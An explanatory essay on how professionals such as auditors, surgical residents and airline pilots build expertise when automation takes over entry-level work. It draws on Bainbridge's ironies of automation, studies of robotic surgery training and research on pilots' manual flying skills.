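# How novices gain expertise when AI does entry-level professional work

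## Bainbridge's warning and how novices become experts

Professions such as law, medicine, accounting and programming train most of their experts on the job. Beginners spend their first years doing routine work under supervision, which teaches them much of the judgment they later apply to other people's work. A formative task is routine junior work that also teaches the skill and judgment a person will need later. AI now does many of these tasks, while employers still expect people to check the results. Automation researchers have long asked whether newcomers can learn to check work they have never done. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of this question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

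Auditing is one example. Carl Mayes, a vice president at the American accountants' professional body, started out as an auditor about 20 years ago by vouching. He compared entries in a company's accounting records with invoices and receipts to check that the transactions were genuine and correctly recorded. Software can now do much of this. In the Journal of Accountancy's *How will accountants learn new skills when AI does the work?*, Mayes argues that auditors must understand the procedure to supervise the software, "even if we're never going to do the procedure ourselves." According to Business Insider's *PwC is training junior accountants to be like managers* (2025), Jenn Kosar, who leads AI assurance at the accounting firm PwC, expects new hires to become "reviewers and supervisors" almost at once and to develop faster as a result.

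A first-year auditor may therefore have to approve a batch of vouching without ever having done any. Telling a harmless mismatch from a suspicious one requires knowing what ordinary invoices look like, and it isn't clear how the recruit would learn that. In an interview for *AI* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, junior accountant Chris MacDonald worries that juniors who check AI output too early will approve something incorrect.

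### The argument of 1983

Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She noted that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. They watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

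Taking over a plant from its automatic controls requires manual skill. Experienced operators can bring the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who once ran the plant well but has since only watched it may handle the controls like a beginner. They would also be taking over at a difficult time, because a plant that needs manual control has probably already begun to malfunction.

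Bainbridge's argument about knowledge matters more for office work. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so an operator who meets an unfamiliar one has to invent a response, which requires an adequate understanding of how the process behaves. She saw two obstacles to gaining and using that understanding. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and this kind of knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness." An operator learns by trying something, seeing how the plant responds, and correcting their mental picture of it.

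Bainbridge doubted that a training course could substitute for experience on the job unless it included practical exercises. Trainees would probably not understand much of the material, because they would lack the framework to make sense of it. They would also not remember much, because they had never connected it with the points in the job where they would need it. Elizabeth Mason, who runs an accounting firm near Phoenix, describes a similar problem in the Journal of Accountancy: graduates understand lease accounting in theory, but if she asks them to book ten leases, they don't know how to build the spreadsheet.

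The people who supervised the automated plants of 1983 had once run plants by hand. Bainbridge wrote that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If she was right, automation could look safe while the former manual operators stayed in their jobs, and problems would appear only after they left.

She reported this as "some concern", not as a finding, and cited no study for it. It is a reasonable inference from a view of how people learn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates it, also cautiously, for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It says users "may never develop" the skills that expertise depends on.

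Monitoring the machine is no easier, because the person monitoring it has to know what correct behaviour looks like. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and by more criteria, nobody can follow each step as it happens, so the monitor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But the computer may be there because human judgment was not good enough, and in that case, Bainbridge concluded, the monitor has "an impossible task."

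Bainbridge's point about speed mostly doesn't carry over from a control room to an office. Someone who takes over a plant in an emergency has minutes or seconds to work out its condition, whereas an auditor can usually set a file aside and think, and Bainbridge herself thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her point about knowledge still applies because it doesn't depend on speed, but the empirical support for extending it to office work is more limited. According to Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, researchers established the classic effects of automation only in trained operators working within bounded domains. Whether those effects hold for untrained users of generative AI is an open question, and a newcomer to a profession is much closer to an untrained user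 than to a trained operator.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Bainbridge's 1983 paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. Experts lose skills they stop using, and newcomers who never do the work by hand fail to gain those skills. Evidence that experts lose skills does not establish that newcomers fail to gain them. If senior staff do worse without the AI after a year of using it, we learn something about forgetting but very little about how a recruit would have learned.

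Medical educators distinguish three possible harms. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, as when an auditor who checked entries against invoices for ten years can no longer spot a doctored invoice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have built it, as when a recruit who has only ever approved the software's matches cannot make one alone. Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as if they were sound practice. For example, if the software regularly lets a certain kind of duplicate invoice through, a recruit may come to believe that such duplicates are fine. Mis-skilling may be the hardest of the three to notice, because the recruit feels competent.

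The origin of the three terms as a group is somewhat unclear. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, credits the grouping to the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, who wrote an article in *The Lancet* of 18 October 2025. Pakenham-Walsh (2025) excerpted that article for an online health forum. But Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) had already defined all three terms in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, which UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) announced on 20 August. They cited a source for their definitions, so the grouping may be older.

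A deskilled expert and a never-skilled newcomer can get the same low score on a single test without AI. Greengrass suggests telling them apart by how quickly they improve with practice. People tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so the expert should recover quickly, while the newcomer would have to learn the skill from scratch. This prediction comes from memory research and still needs testing on people who work with AI. Never-skilling may also affect senior professionals. A physician with decades of experience who lets the AI identify an unfamiliar illness can miss the same lesson a student would.

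### What junior work supplies

Junior work gives beginners practice with feedback and lets them work near people who already know the job. It also produces something valuable, which helps pay for their teaching. AI can remove one of these benefits without removing the others, which is a reason to consider them separately.

The best-known theory of practice comes from Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They explained expert performance as the result of prolonged effort at deliberate practice, meaning demanding activities designed to improve performance. They argued that even among elite performers, individual differences closely follow the amount of such practice. A later critique, *Deliberate practice*, disputes how much the theory explains, because practice was not sufficient to account for the differences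 between individuals in the two most heavily studied fields. The critique gives no reason to think that novices can do without practice.

The theory makes it hard to defend all junior drudgery. In a later book chapter, Ericsson observed that carrying out routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. Erin James, a trainee interviewed by ICAEW, makes a similar point. She no longer has to type bank statements into a spreadsheet because AI does it, and she doubts that the typing would have taught her anything. She still analyses the statements, which on her account is the formative task.

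Yet senior software engineers interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) trace their own skill to many menial jobs that nobody had organised as training. The two views can be reconciled, since Ericsson was describing people who already do the work proficiently. Vouching is not yet routine for a recruit in the first month, but by the thousandth invoice it probably teaches very little. The loss from automation should therefore depend on which tasks the AI takes and how early in a career it takes them.

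People also remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some participants read a pair of words, such as "hot" and "cold", while others see "hot" and the letter "c" and have to supply the second word. Those who supply it tend to recall it better later. Bainbridge drew on a related idea, that people remember data better the more they have processed it for meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. A finished AI analysis raises the same doubt, because the junior reads a conclusion that an earlier junior would have had to reach. But recalling a word is very different from judging a set of accounts, so we can't estimate from the generation effect alone how much learning would be lost.

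Help can still be good for beginners. Research on the expertise reversal effect finds that help which aids a beginner can hinder someone more advanced. Beginners lack a schema, an organised understanding of a type of problem, and guidance substitutes for it. Once they have one, Greengrass explains, the same guidance can become redundant or disruptive. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* describes more experienced technical trainees who may learn less than expected from instruction. The literature is fairly large. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* discusses a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that drew 176 effect sizes from 60 studies.

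Research on expertise reversal concerns instruction, such as a worked solution that the learner studies. Taken alone, it would favour giving novices plenty of AI help and withdrawing it as they improve, which is nearly the opposite of what a hasty reading of Bainbridge suggests. But an AI tool at work often hands over the finished job, and the novice may approve it without studying it. How much the novice learns therefore depends largely on whether the AI explains the step they need to learn or does it for them.

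Some of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down in full and which people learn through practice or beside an expert. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) gives an example from investment banking. Filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but choosing the right model, or noticing an anomaly that the standard checks would miss, takes judgment. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that an apprentice watching a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master could not state.

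Doing routine work puts juniors alongside experienced colleagues. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large American company to study the effects of proximity. Younger engineers who sat with more experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. A firm that no longer needs juniors for routine work may stop placing them with experienced colleagues. Software can replace some of the feedback. David Wood, an accounting professor, told the Journal of Accountancy about a tool he helped build that shows entry-level staff the problems in their spreadsheets before a manager sees them. The tool saves the manager time, but the manager might have used that time to explain something the tool had no rule for.

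Novices can seldom afford an expert's time, so they do routine work cheaply in exchange for teaching. AI that does the same work for less weakens the novice's side of this training bargain.

### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the AI. Assisted performance reflects both the person's ability and the tool's contribution. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a single measurement of it cannot show whether someone is learning more or less from the work. The two scores can move in opposite directions, because a good assistant removes effort, and effort during learning can strengthen memory, as Greengrass notes.

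*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study of high-school students, unrestricted access to generative AI improved performance during practice but lowered exam scores once the access ended. The practice results alone would have made the tool look like a success.

Gan and Gan use a numerical model of an organization whose staff check for errors with the help of an automated checker. With the least informative checker, the organization detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the most informative checker, it detects 99.3 percent while the checker works. Routine practice is then no longer worthwhile for the organization, and its staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first fails. These figures follow from assumed values and don't describe a real workplace, but they show how a manager who sees only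 assisted performance could see it improve while the staff's own ability declines.

An unaided score matters when employers make a junior responsible for approving the AI's work, because they are relying on that person to notice when the AI is wrong. The junior needs some ability that does not come from the AI's answer, since that answer is what is in doubt. For a tool so dependable that nobody needs to check it, one could fairly object that the score measures a situation that rarely arises, because the AI will hardly ever be off.

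Assisted performance shows what people can do with the tool, and the difference between their assisted and unaided performance shows what the tool adds. Only unaided performance shows what they learned. To find out whether AI changed the learning, a researcher has to compare novices who trained with it against similar novices who trained without it, testing both groups on the same task with the AI turned off.

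## Surgical residents and the operating robot

Surgical residents, the qualified doctors who are training to become surgeons, lost much of their practice to the da Vinci system, a robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The robot is remote-controlled and is not AI. A surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient, steers four robotic arms that hold the instruments, and still decides on and makes every cut. But one expert can now do alone an operation that used to need two people, and the second person was usually there to learn.

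Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, described the effect on residents in *Shadow Learning* (2018), printed in Administrative Science Quarterly in 2019. He spent two years at five hospitals comparing robotic surgery with open surgery, in which the surgeon makes a large incision and works by hand. He also interviewed senior surgeons at 13 leading American teaching hospitals, and trainees they considered either high-performing or average. The exact scale of the research is unclear because his articles give different figures. His later article for IEEE Spectrum, reposted by SurgRob as *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), gives 94 operations and 478 hours of observation, while an earlier one for Robohub, *Beyond safety* (2015), gives close to a thousand hours.

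### Why residents stopped operating

In open surgery, the senior surgeon, known as the attending, could not do most of the work without a resident's hands in the patient, as Beane explains in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018). In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), he compares open and robotic surgery through the example of a senior resident, Kristen. She leads an open prostate operation while the attending guides her, then closes the patient and lets a more junior resident put in the last stitches. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic prostate operation, she will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes.

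Fifteen minutes is about 6 percent of that operation, but this was only one resident's experience. Beane estimated in Robohub that the time residents spent doing surgery fell ten- to twenty-fold across his sites. The article gives no breakdown, and he mainly watched urologists, so the figure may not fit other specialties. Still, the loss would matter even if his estimate were far too high.

Attendings knew that residents needed practice, but at the console they could do everything themselves, so letting a resident operate became a choice. Beane watched an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle with the same task for forty. A slower operation keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer, a clumsier one causes more bleeding, and the attending is responsible for both. A slow resident caused problems in open surgery too, but the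 attending had to accept them because the operation required the resident's help. Residents had provided that help in exchange for training, and the robot made it unnecessary.

The practice residents still got was also worse. They spent much of the operation clearing smoke and fluid at the bedside or watching from a second console. When they got the controls, attendings corrected them often and publicly, and sometimes took the controls back. One resident told Beane that after losing the controls "you're just left to think about exactly what you did wrong," whereas in open surgery "you're still working."

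Everyone who finished residency could legally operate with the robot, including those who had barely used it. *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, an extract from Beane's 2024 book, describes Kristen's first robotic operation in her first independent job. It took seven hours when it should have taken three, and the patient lost about ten times as much blood as under her mentor. This is a single operation, chosen to make a point, but her chief of surgery told Beane that most surgeons using the robot were less skilled than they should be because they had only watched others operate.

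### How a minority learned anyway

A few residents did become good robotic surgeons. Beane called their methods shadow learning because they went against the norms of surgical training and were used out of sight. Nobody forbade these methods or punished the residents for using them.

Some residents specialised early. They looked for robotic research projects and mentors, often while still in medical school, and neglected other subjects or their private lives. Most were heading for jobs that required general skills. Beane's data also led him to expect that they would be badly prepared for the urgent manual surgery that is occasionally needed during a robotic operation. If the surgeon nicks a vein, for example, the team may have to detach the robot, cut the patient open and repair the damage by hand.

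Others rehearsed on simulators and with recordings. One resident had watched an hour-long video of a procedure perhaps 200 times. But surgeons often publish a recording because the operation went well, so the videos rarely showed anyone getting out of trouble. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to wait until an operating room was empty, which usually meant staying into the evening. Senior surgeons told Beane that the simulator also included too few of the ways an operation can go wrong. Neither method offered much practice at recovering from mistakes, which is a good example of tacit knowledge.

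Many learned by operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision, which put patients at risk and often violated hospital policy. Some worked for star surgeons who were nominally in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Residents from elite urology departments also rotated into places where the attendings knew less about the robot. According to Beane, those attendings were more willing to hand over the controls, partly because they were less able to recognize poor work. The residents were tense, and they thought they learned because they struggled.

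Successful residents also left less practice for the others, because console time was limited and attendings gave more of it to residents who had shown they could operate. The study can't fully separate the effect of the residents' methods from that of their own traits, since those willing to spend their evenings on a simulator may have been more able or determined to begin with. Even so, it is strong evidence that the approved training was failing, because residents at well-regarded hospitals had to learn outside it.

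### Second consoles and simulators

Intuitive introduced a second console that lets the attending hand over the instruments and take them back immediately, much like the dual controls in a driving instructor's car. At the hospitals Beane studied, the second console did not noticeably increase the time residents spent operating.

Later studies are more encouraging, but most are small. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 of them. In the only randomised trial, 40 medical students tied knots on a simulator, and their speed did not differ significantly between one console and two. A more relevant study followed 126 hysterectomies involving fellows, doctors in specialist training after residency. The fellows' median time at the controls was 39 minutes with one console and 54 minutes with two, and complications did not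 differ significantly. Hospitals cited cost more often than any other obstacle.

Many surgeons don't use the second console. *Teaching landscape of robotic anatomic lung resection* (Bagrodia, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed Intuitive's records of 43,507 American lung operations from 2021 and 2022. A second console was active in 42.9 percent of them, and 36 percent of surgeons never used one, though some may not have had one available. An active console doesn't prove that anyone was teaching, because the analysis counted it whether or not a second person had logged in. Operations with two consoles took a median of 18 more minutes of console time, which fits Beane's account of how teaching slows operations, although harder cases could also explain it.

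The robot logs who moves the instruments, so researchers no longer have to estimate a resident's share. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, examined 59 two-console operations at Ohio State University. Before sitting at a console, every trainee had to assist at the bedside in ten cases and pass a 13-module simulator course. Trainees in their first three years nevertheless accounted for only 2 percent of the active operating time. Senior trainees accounted for 23 percent, and they did more than half the operating in only six of their 42 operations. Their share was highest when freeing a ligament at the base of the lung, at 42 percent, and lowest when dissecting the pulmonary artery, at 14 percent. Half of the eight senior trainees were fellows from another specialty on an elective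 rotation, which probably lowered these figures.

Beane's explanation would predict roughly this, because the attending can still do the whole operation alone, even though dual controls make it easier to hand over and a simulator course makes the trainee safer. A result from Guo and colleagues fits the explanation less well. They found no significant link between the trainee's share of the operation and its length or cost, only slightly more blood loss when trainees did more. If that holds up, attendings may be overestimating the drawbacks of letting trainees operate. I wouldn't rely on it, because the study covered only 59 operations and attendings were free to hand over the easier ones.

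Residents did much more of the operation at a community hospital programme in Cincinnati. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 66 reports from the programme and found that residents had done a median of 51 to 75 percent of the operation. Senior residents filed nearly all the reports, and the most common operation was a groin hernia repair, which the programme classes as simple. Junior residents did no more than a quarter of the operation. Residents may also have been more likely to report cases in which they did a lot. Even so, robotic surgery clearly doesn't always limit residents to a few minutes of operating, and attendings let them do more in a hernia repair than in surgery on a pulmonary artery.

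A dedicated bedside assistant can also free the trainee to operate. In *Robotic training in transplant surgery fellowship*, fellows worked at the console in 91 percent of 692 operations, and a dedicated assistant was at the bedside in 96 percent. Most of the residents and surgeons whom Zhao interviewed considered bedside work essential but thought it soon stopped teaching much.

Simulator requirements still depend largely on the programme. Stanford Department of Surgery's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) sets out tasks that residents must complete before sitting at the console, but Yoder and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American residents had no compulsory national curriculum for robotic surgery. Practice away from patients teaches the basics. In *Robotic enterorrhaphy model for junior residents*, 38 residents practised robotic stitching on a model of the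 bowel, and their average time fell from 18.5 minutes to 13.2 over three sessions, although eight of them had dropped out by the third.

### Whether graduates can operate alone

*Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* cites a finding that 64 percent of final-year urology residents said they could not remove part of a kidney robotically on their own. Residents may underestimate their own skill, though. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026) found in *SIMPL data, complex procedures* that residents consistently rated their own work lower than their attendings did.

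In 1,694 evaluations of final-year residents doing complex stomach and oesophagus operations at 95 American programmes, attendings judged the resident competent in 40.7 percent of the weight-loss operations and 32.4 percent of the others. Only 9 percent of all these operations were robotic, so the robot can't be the main reason for the low ratings. American residents have also worked under limits on their hours since 2003, and their independence in the operating room has declined across many specialties. None of these studies tested new graduates operating alone with the robot, which would be surgery's closest measure of unaided performance.

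### How far the comparison with AI goes

An attending who uses a surgical robot is still operating, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators mostly watched. Attendings therefore keep their skill through daily use, and a hospital that wanted to train more residents would still have people to teach them. If an AI system drafts contracts or writes code, senior staff may stop doing the task as well, and a firm that regretted this ten years later might have nobody left who could teach it.

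A surgical resident can't repeat an operation for practice after the attending has finished, and a mistake can injure someone. A junior auditor can check a batch of invoices by hand after the software has done it and compare the results, which takes only some of the firm's working time. Offices could therefore restore practice for novices much more cheaply than hospitals can, if they are willing to pay for the hours.

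Residents also had too little time to learn both open and robotic surgery, and Beane found that they often mastered neither. Juniors who must learn both to do a task and to supervise software that does it could have the same problem.

Beane's investment bank example, drawn from research by Callen Anthony of New York University, is closer to office work with AI. The bank used algorithms to help value companies, and junior analysts increasingly just pulled the raw reports and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them. This saved the partners time and kept beginners' mistakes away from clients. One group instead had juniors and partners do the analysis together. The work went more slowly and the juniors introduced errors that were hard to catch, but they learned how the whole valuation worked. They also discovered that the software packages, which the bank had treated as interchangeable,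 sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

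## Airline pilots trained on automated aircraft

In a simulator, an airline pilot can repeat the same approach with a failed engine as often as the airline will pay for it, so researchers have been able to switch off the automation and measure what pilots can do alone. Aviation also already has the newcomers Bainbridge worried about, pilots who have spent most of their careers in automated aircraft.

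An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, its autothrottle sets the engine power, and its flight management computer follows a route that the crew enters before departure. Pilots who turn off the autopilot often leave the flight director on, a display that shows which way to steer. Flying on raw data means using neither the autopilot nor the flight director and working out each correction from the basic instruments.

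*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger colleagues who relied on the coloured course line on their displays and lacked the skill and confidence to fly manually. The researcher Veillette suggested in 1995 that pilots who start on highly automated aircraft might never get the chance to develop much manual skill, according to *The influence of training level on manual flight in connection to performance* (Friedrich, Lee and colleagues, 2021).

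Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, describes an accident that shows why manual flying skills still matter. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand. They forgot to select the right mode, so the flight director gave no command to descend. When they noticed, they turned the flight director off and continued on raw data. They had room to correct the error, but the pilot couldn't hold the aircraft steady, let it get too slow and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate, but such a landing doesn't show whether a pilot has lost the skill or never had it.

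### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. All said they had practised raw-data flying a good deal in their initial training, but only two still did so even occasionally.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. When they flew arrivals by hand using raw instrument data, they went off course in one of 48 cases and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. They missed four on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

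The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but they made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out where they were or deciding what came next.

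The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed the altimeter problem, but five didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

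All 16 pilots had once learned hand-flying and radio navigation, so the results for those skills concern loss, although this is inferred because nobody had tested the pilots when the skills were fresh. The results for instrument failures are less clear. Three pilots said they had not had much initial training in puzzling instrument readings, so some of the weakness may be a skill they never gained. The sample is too small to separate the effects of age, recent practice and training era. Casner and colleagues also warned that their findings might not hold if flight schools put less emphasis on manual flying.

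Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. The study had only 16 pilots, and this result is a correlation, so it's also possible that weaker navigators found it harder to concentrate.

### Recent practice, age and training era

Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots with between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying. They flew an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to break off the landing. An examiner rated the manual skills of 78 percent as desirable and those of the other 22 percent as tolerable but notably weaker. Performance depended much more on how much the pilots had flown by hand recently than on how much they had over their careers.

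Pilots who had done little manual flying in the past did not do noticeably worse than the others, which suggests that never-skilling was not the main problem. However, everyone in the sample had just passed a licence check, which would have excluded anyone who had never learned to fly by hand. The results fit a skill that fades without use, but Ebbatson tested each pilot only once and so couldn't observe the fading. *Training for Automation and the Assessment of Manual Flying Skills* (2009), from the British regulator, the CAA, proposed a better design that would follow the same pilots for years and compare each with their own earlier results.

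In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, or co-pilots, from one airline. The airline assigned nearly all of them to take part at random, which limited bias because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the licensing limits on a manual approach. The captains had more than four times as many flight hours, but they had made only about three landings in the previous month, compared with 17 for the first officers. The captains were also 20 years older and had left flight school 20 years earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of recent practice from the effects of age or training era.

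*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) better separated the effect of recent practice from those of age and time since training by including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, for a total of 126 pilots. The short-haul captains had left flight school about 18 years earlier and still made 17 landings a month. The long-haul first officers had left 12 years earlier and made two landings a month. The type of flying was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. If age or time since training mattered most, the long-haul first officers should have flown better than the short-haul captains. Recent practice also predicted performance better than total flight hours did.

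In *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of the same pilots, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) found that long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the runway's guidance beam as short-haul pilots in the most demanding part of the approach. But the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320. The researchers thought that pilots could fly both about equally precisely, but they couldn't rule out an effect of the aircraft. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training era from that of forgetting, because a pilot who left flight school 24 years ago learned under an older system and has had longer to forget.

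The short-haul first officers are the closest match to the newcomers in Bainbridge's argument. They had flown about 70 percent of their hours on the highly automated A320, yet most stayed within the limits. Flight schools had taught them to fly by hand before introducing the automation, and they landed about every other day. Pilots who fly mostly with automation can evidently still be competent at manual flying if they learn it first and keep up some practice. None of these studies includes pilots who skipped manual training, since they couldn't have obtained a licence without it. Friedrich and colleagues tested beginners alongside airline pilots, but they compared amounts of training, not training with and without automation.

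### Hours or demonstrated competence

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York. Congress responded by requiring first officers at U.S. airlines to hold the highest grade of pilot certificate, which generally takes 1,500 flight hours. Airlines could previously hire first officers with a commercial certificate and far fewer hours. The rule took full effect in August 2013.

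Around the same time, other countries were moving away from counting hours. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had introduced the multi-crew pilot licence in 2006. Wikander and Dahlström write in *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence* that the industry had come to agree that its training system, almost 70 years old, had reached its limits. Traditional trainees start alone in small propeller aircraft and work up to airliners. The new licence prepares trainees directly for the co-pilot's job, according to guidance from Singapore's regulator (CAAS, 2020).

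Multi-crew trainees need at least 240 hours of training, including time spent monitoring while someone else flies. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that instructors assess trainees continuously and that hours are not the main measure of success. Simulator practice with a crew replaces much of the solo flying. The course at Etihad Airways, for example, includes 198 hours in advanced training devices and full flight simulators. ICAO's minimum for a traditional commercial licence is similar, at 250 hours, but that licence qualifies its holder to command an aircraft, not only to serve as first officer as the multi-crew licence does.

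The American rule is based on the idea that pilots develop judgment through flying experience. Someone who has flown for long enough will have faced bad weather, faulty equipment and the consequences of their own mistakes, often with nobody else to ask. The multi-crew licence depends instead on instructors being able to work out which judgments a first officer needs to make, recreate those situations in a simulator and check whether the trainee handles them well.

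The usual objection to counting hours is that a logbook doesn't record what the pilot learned. Two pilots can each log 1,500 hours, one in varied weather and the other circling the same airfield on clear days. The training company CAE, which has a commercial interest in the alternative, told FlightGlobal that traditional licences require "exposure times (not experience)". Both Colgan pilots had already flown more than 1,500 hours. The pilots in Casner's study had flown about 18,000 hours on average, and nearly all of them followed a false airspeed reading until they got a stall warning.

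Flight hours do have some link to safety, though. Todd and Thomas (2013), in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, cite a study of American commuter and air-taxi pilots in which those with fewer than 5,000 hours were almost twice as likely to have an accident. Another study they cite linked better decisions in the air to hours in command, but not to total hours. This is a problem for both rules, because the American requirement counts many hours in which the pilot wasn't in command, and the multi-crew licence removes much of the early flying that a trainee would have done in command.

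### How the graduates perform

Australia considered copying the American rule. Todd and Thomas compared pilots who had joined three airlines there by different routes. Some were cadets, whom the airline had trained almost from scratch, and others had first built up flying hours elsewhere. All passed their simulator and in-flight checks. Cadets and other low-hour pilots matched their colleagues overall, but at all three airlines their ratings differed on leadership and situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening around the aircraft and what is likely to happen next. At one airline, that gap was smaller among cadets with five years' experience. So the cadets were competent from the start, but seem to have developed some of their judgment on the job.

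Balkan, Soran and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL*, compared flight recordings from first officers at one airline, 123 with multi-crew licences and 251 with traditional training. The multi-crew graduates had significantly fewer hard landings and were less likely to touch down too far along the runway. This is good evidence against the claim that simulator-heavy training produces poor handling. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to their courses, so differences in selection or later experience could explain some of the result. Recordings of ordinary flights also contain few of the confusing failures that troubled Casner's pilots.

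Captains at airlines that use the licence have generally accepted its graduates, and some prefer them, Rosenkrans (2014) reported from an ICAO symposium. European pilots' representatives approved of how the licence defines and tests skills. But when it was still new, FlightGlobal reported their objection that nobody had shown the course could identify future captains. Balkan and colleagues studied only first officers, so their results don't show whether it can.

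### Practice during airline flights

Regulators now encourage pilots to keep flying by hand after they qualify. The American regulator, the FAA, recommends more opportunities for manual flying and warns airlines against overly prescriptive automation policies, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The European regulator, EASA, updated its guidance in June 2025 and recommends that pilots assess the risks before flying by hand. Airlines don't have to follow these recommendations, and many still discourage or forbid manual practice with passengers on board.

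Halldale's article describes a survey of 23 airlines by Sunjoo Advani, who heads an aviation technology firm. Respondents said pilots avoid manual flying partly because the airline's monitoring software might flag their deviations. One comment was that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, "so how are they ever going to gain the right experience?" The respondents were training managers and chief pilots, not novices, but their explanation is plausible because a newcomer is more likely to make an imperfect approach and has more reason to worry about being flagged.

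Advani also argues that simulators can't fully replace this practice, because they are forgiving and lack real weather, busy traffic and fatigue. This is a reasonable argument against relying on simulators alone, though they let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in the air.

### What other professions lack

Aviation can reproduce its rarest emergencies better than most professions can, and unlike most, it keeps testing people throughout their careers. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. The captains and first officers in Haslbeck's comparison had four simulator sessions a year. Aircraft automation also has published limits. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system in crosswinds stronger than its certified maximum. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether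 developers can set comparable limits for generative AI.

Repeated testing does not catch every problem. A quarter of those captains exceeded the licensing limits despite having four sessions a year. The CAA's researchers found that the licence test shaped course content more than the needs of modern flying did. They also found that they could assess how well trainees understood the automation by simulating malfunctions, such as an autothrottle that fails to engage after take-off, and recommended including this in both initial and later training.

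A national aviation regulator can also require the same training at every airline, so that airlines that train novices properly aren't undercut by those that save money by skipping it. An accounting firm that pays juniors to check invoices by hand can be undercut by firms that don't. But a regulator can impose a costly rule on everyone, too. The 1,500-hour requirement closed airline jobs to many low-hour American pilots, who had to gain flying experience elsewhere, and left regional airlines struggling to find qualified applicants.

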